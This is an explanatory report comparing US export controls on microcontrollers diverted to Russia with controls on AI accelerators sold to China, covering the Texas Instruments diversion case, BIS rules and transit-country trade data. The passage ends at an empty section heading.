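# Controlling exports of cheap microcontrollers and of AI accelerators: Russia and China compared

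## The two kinds of chip and the rules that restrict them

Export controls are laws that forbid the sale of certain goods to certain foreign buyers, or that require the seller to get a government licence first. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of these rules. Since 2022, BIS and its counterparts in allied countries have used them to restrict semiconductor sales to Russia, which wants cheap, ordinary circuits for its missiles and drones, and to Chinese companies, which want the expensive processors that train and run artificial intelligence. Both still get some of these chips through diversion, in which a permitted customer, or someone posing as one, passes the goods on to a forbidden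 one.

Cheap microcontrollers and AI accelerators have little in common, but the same agency controls exports of both, using many of the same legal mechanisms. People who argue about one control often cite the other.

### A microcontroller and an AI accelerator

A microcontroller is a whole computer on one small chip, with a processor, memory and connections for input and output, and it runs a single device. In an oven, it reads the temperature and switches the heater; in a drone, it reads a gyroscope and adjusts a motor. Texas Instruments introduced the MSPM0C1104 in 2025 as the world's smallest microcontroller. It measures 1.38 square millimetres and costs around 20 cents apiece in lots of a thousand. It needs a battery or other low-voltage supply, a circuit board, a few parts that cost pennies, and a program that an engineer loads once. It never has to contact its manufacturer or a network.

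The chips that investigators recover from Russian weapons are often larger and more expensive than microcontrollers. They include signal processors, memory chips, amplifiers and programmable logic, priced from under a dollar to hundreds of dollars. "Microcontroller" can serve as shorthand for the whole group, because the same shops and dealers sell them all.

The industry ships about 30 billion microcontrollers a year, at an average price below a dollar. Half a dozen companies make most of them (Infineon, NXP, Renesas, STMicroelectronics, Microchip and Texas Instruments), and dozens of smaller firms, several of them Chinese, make the rest. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded in *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) that Russia nevertheless has few ready substitutes for the American parts, and that its attempts to replace or copy them have failed.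 Switching is hard partly because engineers write a weapon's software and lay out its circuit boards around particular chips, so a new chip can require a new design and new tests. By early 2024 Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had catalogued 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, of which 2,007 (72%) were American.

An AI accelerator is a large processor that does many simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in training and running an AI model. Nvidia's H200 is at the centre of the recent disputes over China. It costs roughly $30,000 and draws up to 700 watts. It is of little use alone, and eight of them normally sit in one server with ordinary processors, network cards and fans. Such a server weighs about 130 kilograms and draws about 10 kilowatts. In November 2026 Nvidia reported that it had shipped a newer and larger system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which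 is a liquid-cooled cabinet that holds 72 accelerators. A buyer needs a building with industrial power and cooling to make use of these systems.

Accelerators are also far scarcer. Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data-centre products in the three months to October 25, 2026. That would buy about 3.6 million H200s at $30,000 each, but Nvidia probably sold fewer chips than that, since newer models cost more and the total includes networking equipment. Nvidia dominates the market, AMD comes second, and Google and Amazon design accelerators mainly for their own data centres. Nearly all of these companies rely on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Because models differ so much in computing power, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the H200's predecessor.

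AI accelerators are far bulkier and more expensive than microcontrollers. Several big Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in 2026, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. In eight-chip servers, 10,000 H200s weigh more than 160 tonnes, and the chips alone cost about $300 million. Ten thousand of the small Texas Instruments chips, laid edge to edge, would not cover a postcard, and they cost about $2,000.

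### How each chip reaches its buyer

A company that needs a million microcontrollers for washing machines may buy them directly from the manufacturer. Almost everyone else buys from a reseller. Authorised distributors, such as Arrow, Avnet, Mouser and DigiKey, have contracts with the chipmakers and stock a wide range of parts, many of which they sell individually online. Some chipmakers also run their own online shops. Sub-distributors buy from the authorised distributors and serve smaller markets. Independent brokers have no contract with the chipmaker and deal in surplus stock. For example, a factory that ordered 50,000 chips and used 40,000 will sell the rest to anyone who asks.

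The manufacturer knows less about who has its chips after each resale. It can ask its distributors for point-of-sale data (records of who bought what), but those records don't cover resales by companies outside its distribution contracts. The number of sales is also very large. The Senate subcommittee cited testimony that Russia imported $8.8 billion of high-priority goods in more than 800,000 separate transactions between January and October 2023. The average transaction was therefore no more than $11,000, and the total includes machine tools and bearings as well as chips.

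Accelerators have a shorter distribution chain. Nvidia supplies chips, boards and cabinet designs to a limited number of server makers, among them Supermicro, Dell and Foxconn, which build the machines and sell them to data-centre operators. Of Nvidia's $107.6 billion, $60.1 billion came from "hyperscale" customers, the few well-known companies with the largest data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. The other $47.5 billion, nearly triple the figure a year earlier, came from smaller cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses. Sellers know much less about many of these customers, and a front company would stand out far less among them than among the hyperscalers.

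### Two legal tools that both regimes use

American export law applies to goods that leave the United States, but many chips never enter the country. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and much of the world's commodity chip production is in Asia and Europe. BIS controls such chips through the foreign direct product rule, which covers a chip made abroad if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment to produce it and if it is bound for a country or buyer that the rule names. Practically every chip factory contains some American equipment, so the rule can apply to practically every chip.

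The first version of the foreign direct product rule dates from 1959. The Senate subcommittee traced its revival to 2013 and 2014, when BIS applied it to military and satellite goods for China. In 2020 BIS wrote a version against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. It added two more for Russia and Belarus after the invasion of Ukraine, and another in October 2022 for advanced chips going to China. In February 2023, after Russia had begun to use Iranian-made drones, BIS extended the rule to Iran and included ordinary goods that normally need no export licence.

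The other shared tool is the Entity List, a BIS list of firms and persons to whom nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. By August 2024 BIS had added more than 1,000 names from over 35 countries because of suspected links to Russia's military. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. Because the list works by name, it does not cover newly registered companies. BIS tried to close part of this gap in September 2025 with a rule that extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule about six weeks later, in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. For now, the restrictions on a listed firm do not automatically apply to its subsidiaries.

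### The rules for Russia

BIS announced its main Russia controls on February 24, 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion. They required a licence to export a wide range of technology, including semiconductors, and BIS would normally refuse applications. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and other allies adopted similar rules. Over the next two years, the United States and its allies extended the controls to more and more everyday goods.

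So broad a ban gives a customs officer little idea of where to look first. The allies therefore drew up the Common High Priority List, 50 types of goods that Russia's arms industry most needs, each identified by a six-digit customs code. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a study from the Kyiv School of Economics, set out its six tiers:

| Tier | Goods |
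|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits, which Russia does not make for itself and few firms worldwide supply |
| 2 | Other electronics, such as wireless and satellite-navigation parts, which Russia may be able to make in part |
| 3.A | Further electronic components with a broader range of suppliers, including digital cameras |
| 3.B | Mechanical and other parts, including bearings and optical components |
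| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronic components and circuit boards |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools and their components |

Microcontrollers belong to tier 1. A customs code identifies the type of product but not its quality or purpose. The code for "processors and controllers" covers both a part bound for a dishwasher factory and an identical part bound for a missile plant. Only the customer differs, so the control depends on sellers checking their customers. BIS warns sellers by sending "red flag" letters to companies whose customers may have passed goods on illegally, and "supplier list" letters that name suspicious firms not yet on any public list. The Senate subcommittee judged that the four American chipmakers it examined fell well short of what this system requires.

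### The rules for China

The controls on AI chips use a measurement instead. The first set, of October 7, 2022, restricted a chip if it passed two thresholds together. One was a score of 4,800, which BIS later named total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

The other threshold was a connection speed to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, then its standard accelerator, performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 624 × 8 = 4,992, and its connections ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. It met both thresholds, so it was restricted. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a legal alternative that used the same processor with the connections slowed to 400 gigabytes per second.

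BIS responded a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped connection speed as a criterion and added performance density, defined as TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The change was meant to stop sellers from avoiding the controls by supplying many small chips instead of one large one. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A lower band covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

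Nvidia again designed a chip to stay within the limits, the H20. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, and with an area of about 814 square millimetres its density is 2.9, so it met neither test for the lower band. It kept very fast memory, though, which matters a great deal for running trained AI models. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 anyway. The Chinese business outlet Caixin, in *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), described this as a bargaining chip in the tariff dispute between the two countries. In July the administration told Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue.

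A much larger concession followed on December 8, 2025, when, as JD Supra recounted, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, for a 25% fee to the government. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, between six and seven times that of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026, put the policy into law. The bureau now reviews license applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X, at about 20,900, is just under the TPP limit. For more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's B200, the bureau presumes it will deny a license.

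Under the January rule, the exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders and that shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American users have received. The Chinese customer must screen the people who use its machines remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The easier policy covers only exports from the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan must first go to America, where it incurs a 25% tariff, before it is shipped to China.

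Few chips have reached Chinese buyers. Washington approved ten buyers, but Beijing, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology, restricted the imports. AsiaOne reported in November 2026 that around 600,000 H200s were being held in storage in Hong Kong. Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25, or perhaps 80,000 chips if each cost $30,000. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the shipments had stopped but gave no reason.

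As of December 2026, a seller can still apply to send an H200 to China, but Nvidia is not shipping any. Other rules limit Chinese access to chips through other countries. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) guidance from May confirmed that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence for advanced chips delivered anywhere in the world. That requirement did not cover shipments to Malaysia for a buyer with no Chinese parent, but a new rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers, and restores lapsed requirements for a longer list of countries. It also restricts the sale of chips for data centres that rent large amounts of computing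 to Chinese firms. The worldwide foreign direct product rule for AI chips remains in force. The AI Diffusion Rule, a global licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced, is mostly gone.

### What each control is meant to achieve

The export controls on Russia are a wartime measure. Risinger and colleagues contrasted them with the sanctions of 2014, which aimed to weaken Russia's oil and gas industry slowly. The 2022 controls were meant to act quickly, by reducing Russia's capacity to fight in Ukraine and to rebuild its forces afterwards. Delaying missile production therefore counts as a success, even if the factory gets the parts the following year.

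The United States is trying to stay ahead of China over many years. Morrison Foerster described the purpose of the controls as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can get for the most advanced AI models, civilian or military. The January 2026 rule reflects this relative aim, since its conditions are meant partly to ensure that China's computing capability does not overtake America's. A government with that aim can allow some sales and debate how many, whereas no one in Washington proposes licensing even a limited number of missile parts for Russia.

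The features that matter most for enforcement differ as follows.

| | Microcontrollers for Russia | AI accelerators for China |
|---|---|---|
| Unit value | Cents to tens of dollars; some specialised parts cost hundreds | About $30,000 per chip; hundreds of thousands of dollars per server |
| Number of transactions | Over 800,000 in ten months of 2023, for all high-priority goods | Far fewer; one order can cover thousands of chips |
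| Number of sellers | Dozens of makers and a very large number of distributors and brokers | Two main makers, a limited number of server makers, and their resellers |
| Visibility after sale | Almost none once the chip leaves an authorised distributor | Better: the chip needs a server, a data centre and a large power supply |
| Substitutes | Many similar parts on the world market, but a change can force a redesign | Chinese accelerators, weaker and in short supply |
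| Quantity the buyer needs | Dozens to hundreds of circuits per missile | Thousands to tens of thousands of chips for one large cluster |

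## Texas Instruments chips ordered through Russian websites

Texas Instruments (TI), of Dallas, makes tens of billions of chips a year, mostly simple parts that manage power or carry signals. Nearly everything with a plug or a battery contains at least one, as do many Russian weapons. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chips From Texas Instruments, Others Flow to Russia Despite Ban* (2023), which drew on Russian customs data from the nonprofit C4ADS, TI and its rival Analog Devices were the biggest makers of the American chips that reached companies linked to Russia's military that year. On December 9, 2024, Bloomberg reporters Alberto Nardelli, Ian King and Andy Lin showed how some of these chips got there, using documents they had obtained that traced orders from Russian websites through firms in Hong Kong to Russian arms makers.

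### From a Russian website to an arms maker

Two Russian sites, Getchips and Altchips, worked much like any parts dealer's online shop. They listed stock and prices for TI chips, and these figures tracked those in TI's own shop. Artemchuk (2024), in *Russia uses American online store to buy weapons components*, put the price premium at 40%. Kyiv Independent's *Russian military suppliers exploit loophole to source US microchips* attributed the premium to shipping and payment costs.

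Artemchuk wrote that the Russian government first had to approve a purchase, and that the goods then travelled through at least one other country. Ukrinform's *Russia keeps purchasing U.S. microchips for arms production despite sanctions* gave the fullest account of the route. The intermediaries included three Hong Kong subsidiaries of Shenzhen trading companies: Sure Technology, Chipower Electronics and Horsway Tech. One of the three had announced that it was hiring Russian speakers. TI or its distributors saw only a sale to a trading company in Hong Kong. The chips went on to Russia mainly through a shipping company, Sea Global SCM, and the airline Aeroflot. A group of distributors with registered addresses on one street in Yekaterinburg then delivered them to customers, some of them arms makers.

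How the Russian sites got TI's stock figures remains unclear. TI gives approved partners an API, a connection that lets their computers read its prices and stock automatically. Some partners, such as price-comparison sites, combine this data with other sources and pass it on through their own APIs. Artemchuk reported that the Russian distributors had copied the information from a Western company's website, which Bloomberg could not identify. This is consistent with TI's statement, printed in full in Tom's Hardware's *Alarming amount of Texas Instrument chips found in Russian-based weapons in Ukraine*, which denied that the company had ever given a Russian firm or website an API connection. TI also said that it blocks Russian internet addresses, though Ukrinform noted that Russian users can get around this with a VPN, a service that hides their location.

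The copied catalogue saved Russian buyers some time checking stock. If TI found the leak and closed it, the Hong Kong companies could still buy as before.

### An order of about $1,500

One large Russian distributor handled more than 4,000 orders for TI products, worth about $6 million in all. Nearly $4 million of that was for military companies. The second-hand accounts disagree about the period: the Kyiv Independent gave August 2023 to August 2024, while Tom's Hardware and UNITED24 Media gave the first eight months of 2024. The average order is the same either way:

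$6,000,000 ÷ 4,000 orders = $1,500 per order

If the $6 million includes the 40% premium, the average order cost only about $1,070 at TI's prices. The orders covered hundreds of thousands of chips, which implies roughly 50 to 250 chips per order, at $6 to $30 each.

When a Hong Kong trader orders a hundred power modules, nothing about the order itself gives the seller a reason to stop it. A small maker of heating controls, a repair firm or a university laboratory might place a similar order. TI took in $17.5 billion in 2023 and screens about 4 million orders a year, so its average order is around $4,400, although a few very large customers pull that figure up. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that Russia arms itself largely with ordinary chips that also go into consumer products. Ukrinform's list of the TI parts in greatest demand included flip-flops, which are circuits that store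 a single bit, and modules that step a voltage down. Most of TI's 80,000 products fall into the lowest category of export control and normally ship without a licence, according to *Statement of Shannon Thompson* (2024), a TI vice-president's testimony to the Senate.

A small order can still matter to an arms maker. President Zelensky said that the 2,000 or so Shahed-type drones Russia launched in October 2024 required more than 170,000 imported components, or about 85 each. The average order in Bloomberg's records may therefore have contained about as many chips as one drone has foreign parts, though those parts come from many manufacturers.

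A long series of such orders looks less ordinary. If the three Hong Kong companies had shared the 4,000 orders equally, each would have placed more than 1,300. Nine days after Bloomberg published its report, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2024), chair of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cited it in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. He wrote that TI had allegedly missed clear warning signs at three companies in its distribution chain: their purchases had surged, and they gave Hong Kong addresses that front companies often use. Under American and European guidance, sellers should look harder at a customer in either situation. If the allegation is right, TI could have become suspicious without knowing anything about the Russian end of the chain.

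### How TI screened its customers

Three months before the Bloomberg report, Thompson had described TI's safeguards to the subcommittee. TI stopped selling to Russia and Belarus in February 2022, before the law required it to, and it forbids customers and distributors to resell there. It screens each customer when the account is opened, then screens both the customer and the order when the order comes in and again just before shipment. Its screening software flags near-matches as well as exact ones, which leads to tens of thousands of manual reviews a quarter. TI cancels thousands of orders a year.

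The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which published its own report on the day Thompson testified, found that this screening depended heavily on names already under suspicion. TI compared customers with government lists of restricted parties and with its own lists, compiled from police reports, news stories and its own dealings. Staff checked a commercial risk database, which shows who owns a company and whom it trades with, only when a name seemed to match, and sometimes not even then. AMD, Analog Devices and Intel used such databases from the start. The difference matters most for a newly registered trading company, because its name is on no list, so TI would find no match and nobody there would look up its owners.

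Two days before the hearing, TI told the subcommittee that it also used data from the Trade Integrity Project, a free service that lists companies outside Russia with a history of sending high-priority goods there. The subcommittee could not establish whether TI checked every customer against this data.

TI's online shop was another weak point. BIS once asked the company about purchases by a person who appeared to be involved in diversion to Russia. The only information TI could supply was that the buyer had ticked a box confirming that they were not a military end user or that the chips were not for military use. The subcommittee found that the website did not appear to require buyers to name an end user. Thompson testified that every customer must describe its business and the intended use of the chips. Both accounts can be true, because a trader can describe a plausible use without saying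 who will receive the goods.

This weakens one of TI's main arguments. Direct sales made up about 75% of its revenue in 2023, up from 35% in 2019, and Thompson said the shift had given TI a better view of its buyers. Selling directly removes one layer of resellers, but if the direct customer is itself a reseller, TI knows little more than the name on the account.

### How chips leak through distributors

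The other quarter of TI's revenue came through eight authorised distributors, six of them American and two Japanese. A distributor checks its own customers, and the manufacturer relies on those checks. A customer who passes them can resell the chips to someone neither company has checked. TI's yearly audits covered inventory, and it considered auditing how well a distributor screened customers only when it had a particular concern.

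In July 2023 someone emailed a TI investigator to report that a customer of TI's largest distributor was diverting chips to Russia. The message named the part families and the companies they were meant for, and included photographs of the boxes. TI investigated, and both it and the distributor eventually blocked the customer. But TI never audited the distributor, so it missed a chance to learn whether the same weakness had let in other buyers.

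Intel did not routinely audit its distributors' export controls either. AMD and Analog Devices did, but neither audited every distributor each year. An AMD audit official told the subcommittee that such audits were "not difficult", so cost was probably not the main obstacle.

All four companies found suspect buyers only after BIS gave them customs data in early 2024. Each compared the data with its records of customers and distributors' customers, found companies that might be supplying Russia, and took steps to end the sales. The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, had published a report based on similar data in June 2023, and commercial databases had also included such data. AMD later ran a special search of one such database and found 11 more suspect companies.

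Analog Devices had tightened its controls earlier, without being prompted. After the invasion it reviewed its whole compliance programme, stopped selling to brokers and resellers, and set up a team to look for signs of grey-market resale in its sales and inventory data. The team blocked $66 million of sales in the 2023 fiscal year, eleven times the value of the orders in Bloomberg's records. Some of those buyers may have had nothing to do with Russia, so the strict screening may also have cost the company legitimate sales.

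### Should chipmakers have the same duties as banks?

The subcommittee argued that chipmakers should learn from banks, which have long had to watch for money laundering. American banks must examine customers according to the risk they pose, maintain a compliance programme approved by the board, and report suspicious activity to the government. In 2013 two regulators each fined TD Bank $37.5 million for being too slow to spot and report such activity. Chipmakers mostly design their own compliance programmes. BIS will review a company's plan for free, but in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years it reviewed only four from semiconductor-related companies, none from the firms under investigation.

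Elina Ribakova of the KSE Institute told the subcommittee that several financial institutions, but no chipmakers, had contacted the institute after its June 2023 report to ask how they could use the data.

The subcommittee reasoned that banks manage to monitor money, which is even easier to substitute than chips. But a bank transfer goes from one regulated institution to another, and each has to know its own customer and keep records that investigators can put together. When a broker sells a box of chips to another broker, neither has to tell the manufacturer, so after the first sale or two, chips are more like cash than bank deposits.

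Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, has said that Western parts usually reach Russia through three or four intermediaries, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026). Even with a distributor's sales records, TI could not normally trace the chips past the second intermediary.

Checks on new orders also can't recover chips that TI has already sold. Thompson noted that chips made 10 or 15 years ago still work, that TI sold over 100 billion chips in 2021 and 2022 alone, and that Russian weapons contain parts TI began selling as early as 1993. But Russia also gets new parts. Ukrainian military intelligence published the date codes of 12 parts from a drone shot down in August 2026, and seven were from that year. YAC News listed TI among the companies whose parts were in the drone, though the 2026 parts it described individually came from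 other manufacturers.

A chipmaker cannot reasonably promise that none of its products will reach Russia. But most of the failures the subcommittee found were in the first or second sale, where the company or its distributor had records to examine. Similarly, a bank doesn't know what happens to cash after a customer withdraws it, but regulators judge the bank on whether it noticed odd activity in the account. A chipmaker can be judged the same way on whether it noticed a sudden surge of orders from a Hong Kong trading company.

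Customs data can also help trace later sales, because a Russian import record may name the foreign company that shipped the goods. If that company also buys from TI or its distributor, the match exposes the diversion even though TI never saw the shipment. The comparison that BIS requested in 2024 relied on such matches. It fails when one firm buys the chips and another ships them to Russia, unless an investigator can connect the two.

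Better screening would also stop honest orders. Suppose that 4,000 of TI's 4 million yearly orders were bound for Russia, and that a new check caught 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest:

Correct alarms: 4,000 × 0.90 = 3,600

False alarms: 3,996,000 × 0.01 = 39,960

Only about one alarm in twelve would be correct. These rates are invented, but they imply roughly 44,000 reviews a year, which a company that already does tens of thousands every quarter could manage. The harder problem is that legitimate customers would wait longer for parts, and some would buy from a competitor.

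A chipmaker might also prefer not to know where its chips end up, but American export rules cover this case. A "knowing" violation includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and the authorities may infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids the facts. Blumenthal complained that BIS had not made full use of this power, had relied too much on voluntary good practice, and had not required outside reviews of companies' programmes. BIS could change all three even if no one can trace a chip through its fourth resale.

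### Changes in 2025 and 2026

By the time the subcommittee reported, Analog Devices planned to audit every distributor's export controls annually from its 2025 fiscal year and to seek an outside assessment of its own programme. TI said it had added data sources and closer manual checks for customers and certain parts. Its public statement, *TI issued the following statement on Russia*, describes a more reactive approach, in which the company requires distributors and customers to obey export law and acts if it learns that they have not.

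BIS made its most forceful move against a large distributor in October 2025, over a different war. Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported that the agency had put Chinese and Hong Kong units of Arrow Electronics on the Entity List on October 8 because American parts sold through them had turned up in drones used by the Houthis and other Iran-backed groups. Arrow stopped sending TI products to the listed units, according to the parts supplier Sourceability. Ten days after the listing, Arrow said the government was reversing it. BIS formally removed the units in November, citing their commitments to improve export compliance and information about how they were related (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

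The threat worked quickly because Arrow has a large legitimate business to protect, whereas a small trading company can close and reopen under a new name. The suspended 50% ownership rule would have let BIS restrict firms like the three in Hong Kong by listing their parents in Shenzhen. YAC News reported that, as of late November 2026, BIS had added no company to the list for supplying Russia in more than a year. Chipmakers that screen mainly against lists therefore rely on increasingly old information.

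A court may decide how much more the companies must do to prevent diversion. In December 2025, five Ukrainian plaintiffs sued TI, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser in Texas over Russian missile and drone attacks. According to their complaint, as quoted in The Texas Lawbook, the companies had ample notice of diversion and failed to take reasonable measures against it. The defendants got the cases moved to federal court in February (Curriden, 2026, *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court*) and asked the judge in May to dismiss them.

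Curriden (2026) described the hearing in *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*. TI's lawyer, Tom Melsheimer, argued that the plaintiffs had to show not only that chips were found in Russian weapons, but that they came from these companies and got there through misconduct. He said his clients sold lawful products and did not know how they had reached the weapons. Intel's lawyer added that federal export law preempts claims under state law. Robert Julian, for the plaintiffs, replied that the same federal law obliges sellers to know their customers and look for red flags. Judge Sidney Fitzwater asked how a court was to know what ordinary care meant for a chipmaker, and Julian answered, "Expert testimony and common sense." The judge promised a ruling in the coming weeks. If he let the case go to trial, a Texas jury could set the standard of care that BIS has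 largely left to the companies.

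## Kazakhstan, India and Hong Kong: how Russia's supply moved, and what Russia pays

The Hong Kong companies that ordered TI chips for Russia became known because reporters obtained the orders. Investigators usually have less evidence and rely mainly on trade statistics, which record how much of a product one country sold to another in a given month but don't identify the buyer or seller. They use these statistics to look for transit countries, the third countries through which controlled goods pass on their way to Russia.

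Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures after the invasion, so researchers add up what other countries report selling to it. The *Russian foreign trade tracker* (2022), a running dataset from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, combines the figures of 38 countries that accounted for 80% of Russia's trade. Their records are comparable because nearly all countries use the same six-digit customs codes. According to *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*, tier 1 of the Common High Priority List (CHP) consists of only four of these codes, those for processors and controllers, memories, amplifiers, and other integrated circuits.

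To find a transit country, an analyst compares a country's imports under one of these codes with its prewar imports and with its exports to Russia. Suppose a country used to import $2 million of processors a year and exported almost none to Russia. If its imports rise to $40 million and its exports to Russia rise to $35 million, and nobody has built an electronics factory there, most of the new chips are probably going to Russia.

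The method works only if the diverted goods are a large part of the country's trade. If a country normally imports $10 million of chips a year, an extra $100 million would make its imports eleven times as large. If it imports $50 billion, the same $100 million would add 0.2%, far less than the usual variation from year to year.

### Kazakhstan: a huge multiple of a small number

Kazakhstan bought very few American chips before the war. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations collected export records from AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and TI, and found that the four companies together shipped over 550 times as many chips there in 2023 as in 2021. The *PSI Staff Memo to Members on Sanctions Hearing* (2024) reports that the increase was even larger in 2022.

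| Country | Exports in 2022 as a multiple of 2021 | Exports in 2023 as a multiple of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Almost 1,000 | Over 550 |
| Armenia | Over 28 | Nearly 12 |
| Turkey | More than 2 | 2.4 |
| Finland | About 1.5 | 1.2 |

Exports to Georgia also rose more than 34-fold in 2022. The subcommittee saw few plausible explanations for such rapid growth other than the war.

The multiples don't show how many chips were involved, but the subcommittee's other figures imply that Kazakhstan took at most about one in every thousand chips exported to these five countries in 2021. Exports to the five together nearly doubled from 2021 to 2022, and exports to each of them rose, so Kazakhstan's increase, about 999 times its 2021 imports, cannot have been larger than the five countries' 2021 total. The records count individual chips whatever their price, so a reel of cheap voltage regulators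 affects the multiple far more than a few expensive processors.

Exports to Kazakhstan fell by almost half between 2022 and 2023. Sellers and officials may have noticed the surge and blocked some buyers, or the buyers may have moved to a less conspicuous country. Kazakhstan's own statistics might help settle this, but Risinger and colleagues found none more recent than February 2024. Kazakhstan and Russia both belong to the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union, so goods that have entered one country can cross into the other without a customs check.

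### India: a letter to the banks

India's reported exports to Russia rose abruptly in 2024. The increase was in tier 3.A, which includes transistors and other single-function electronic parts, navigation equipment and digital cameras. In 2023, Russia imported an average of between $1 million and $10 million of these goods from India each month. Risinger and colleagues found that these imports reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, when only China sold Russia more. In September they fell by 95%, to $7 million.

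They linked the fall to a letter that Wally Adeyemo, then the US Deputy Treasury Secretary, reportedly sent to the Indian Banks' Association in July, hinting that banks handling payments for sensitive goods could face sanctions themselves. Executive Order 14114 of December 2023 had given the Treasury that power. Such secondary sanctions punish foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party, even if the deal is legal in their own country, whereas ordinary American sanctions bind American companies and citizens. A foreign bank can lose its accounts at American banks, and it can hardly make payments in dollars without them.

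A bank, like the distributor Arrow, has far more to lose than a small trading company. The bank might earn a few thousand dollars in fees on a million-dollar payment for electronics, while its dollar business may be worth billions. A few dozen banks may also handle payments for thousands of traders, so one letter can reach them all.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because exports nearly doubled between June and August and peaked the month after the letter. Orders that customers had already paid for might explain the delay. Risinger and colleagues also mentioned a lesser cause, the two governments' efforts to balance trade that had grown very quickly. Malaysia's sales of bearings and similar parts to Russia peaked in the same month, at $20 million, and were below $1 million in most months of 2025. That fall would fit a general tightening by banks, but Risinger and colleagues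 did not say what caused it.

A fall in reported exports could also mean that sellers had started to hide the trade, since American pressure gives countries and companies a reason to do so. India has still remained a route for some goods. ZN.ua's *Росія імпортує через Індію європейські товари подвійного призначення*, a Ukrainian summary of a Politico article, described India as an important channel for sensitive European technology and warned that its new trade agreements with Britain and the EU would make controls even harder.

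Chinese banks also seem to have responded to the threat, though less consistently. A source close to the Russian government complained to Reuters that China "sometimes" lets Russia down and stops payments (reprinted in The Moscow Times, 2025).

### Hong Kong: too large for a surge to show

Hong Kong is the most important of the three places and the one where the method fails. It makes few chips but re-exports enormous numbers of them. In October 2026 it exported goods worth $97.5 billion, 65.6% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong exports surge 65.6 pct year on year in October* (2026). The Hong Kong government attributed the growth to AI-related electronics. This boom makes Russia's much smaller purchases even harder to see, and it is similarly hard to find diverted AI servers in Malaysia's or Singapore's trade.

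The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that shipments from the four American chipmakers to Hong Kong fell in both 2022 and 2023, though they remained orders of magnitude larger than shipments to Kazakhstan. Hong Kong's recorded exports of high-priority goods to Russia have fallen by more than half since the invasion. An analyst who relied only on these two usual comparisons might conclude that Hong Kong had largely stopped supplying Russia.

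KSE's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (October 14, 2026) compared the official statistics with data on individual Russian import transactions. It estimated that the flow from Hong Kong had roughly doubled since the invasion. For circuits, wireless parts and other electronics (tiers 1, 2 and 3.A), the transaction data suggested three or four times as much trade as Hong Kong had recorded.

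KSE put the total gap for Hong Kong at $5 billion to $6 billion. That is a lot of electronics for an arms industry, but Hong Kong exports that much in less than two days at its October 2026 rate. Part of any such gap arises because importers usually include freight and insurance in a shipment's value and exporters don't, but shipping costs cannot triple the value of a box of chips. Some sellers may have declared a different destination, and some goods sold by Hong Kong companies may have left from somewhere else.

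StateWatch's *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2026), a Ukrainian investigation, found that 38% of the suppliers it examined had been set up after February 24, 2022, and that people from Russia or other former Soviet countries had founded more than 20%. The Hong Kong government has said it will enforce only United Nations sanctions. Russia can veto any UN sanctions against itself in the Security Council, so in practice a Hong Kong trader who supplies Russia breaks no local sanctions law.

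### How far did Russia's imports fall?

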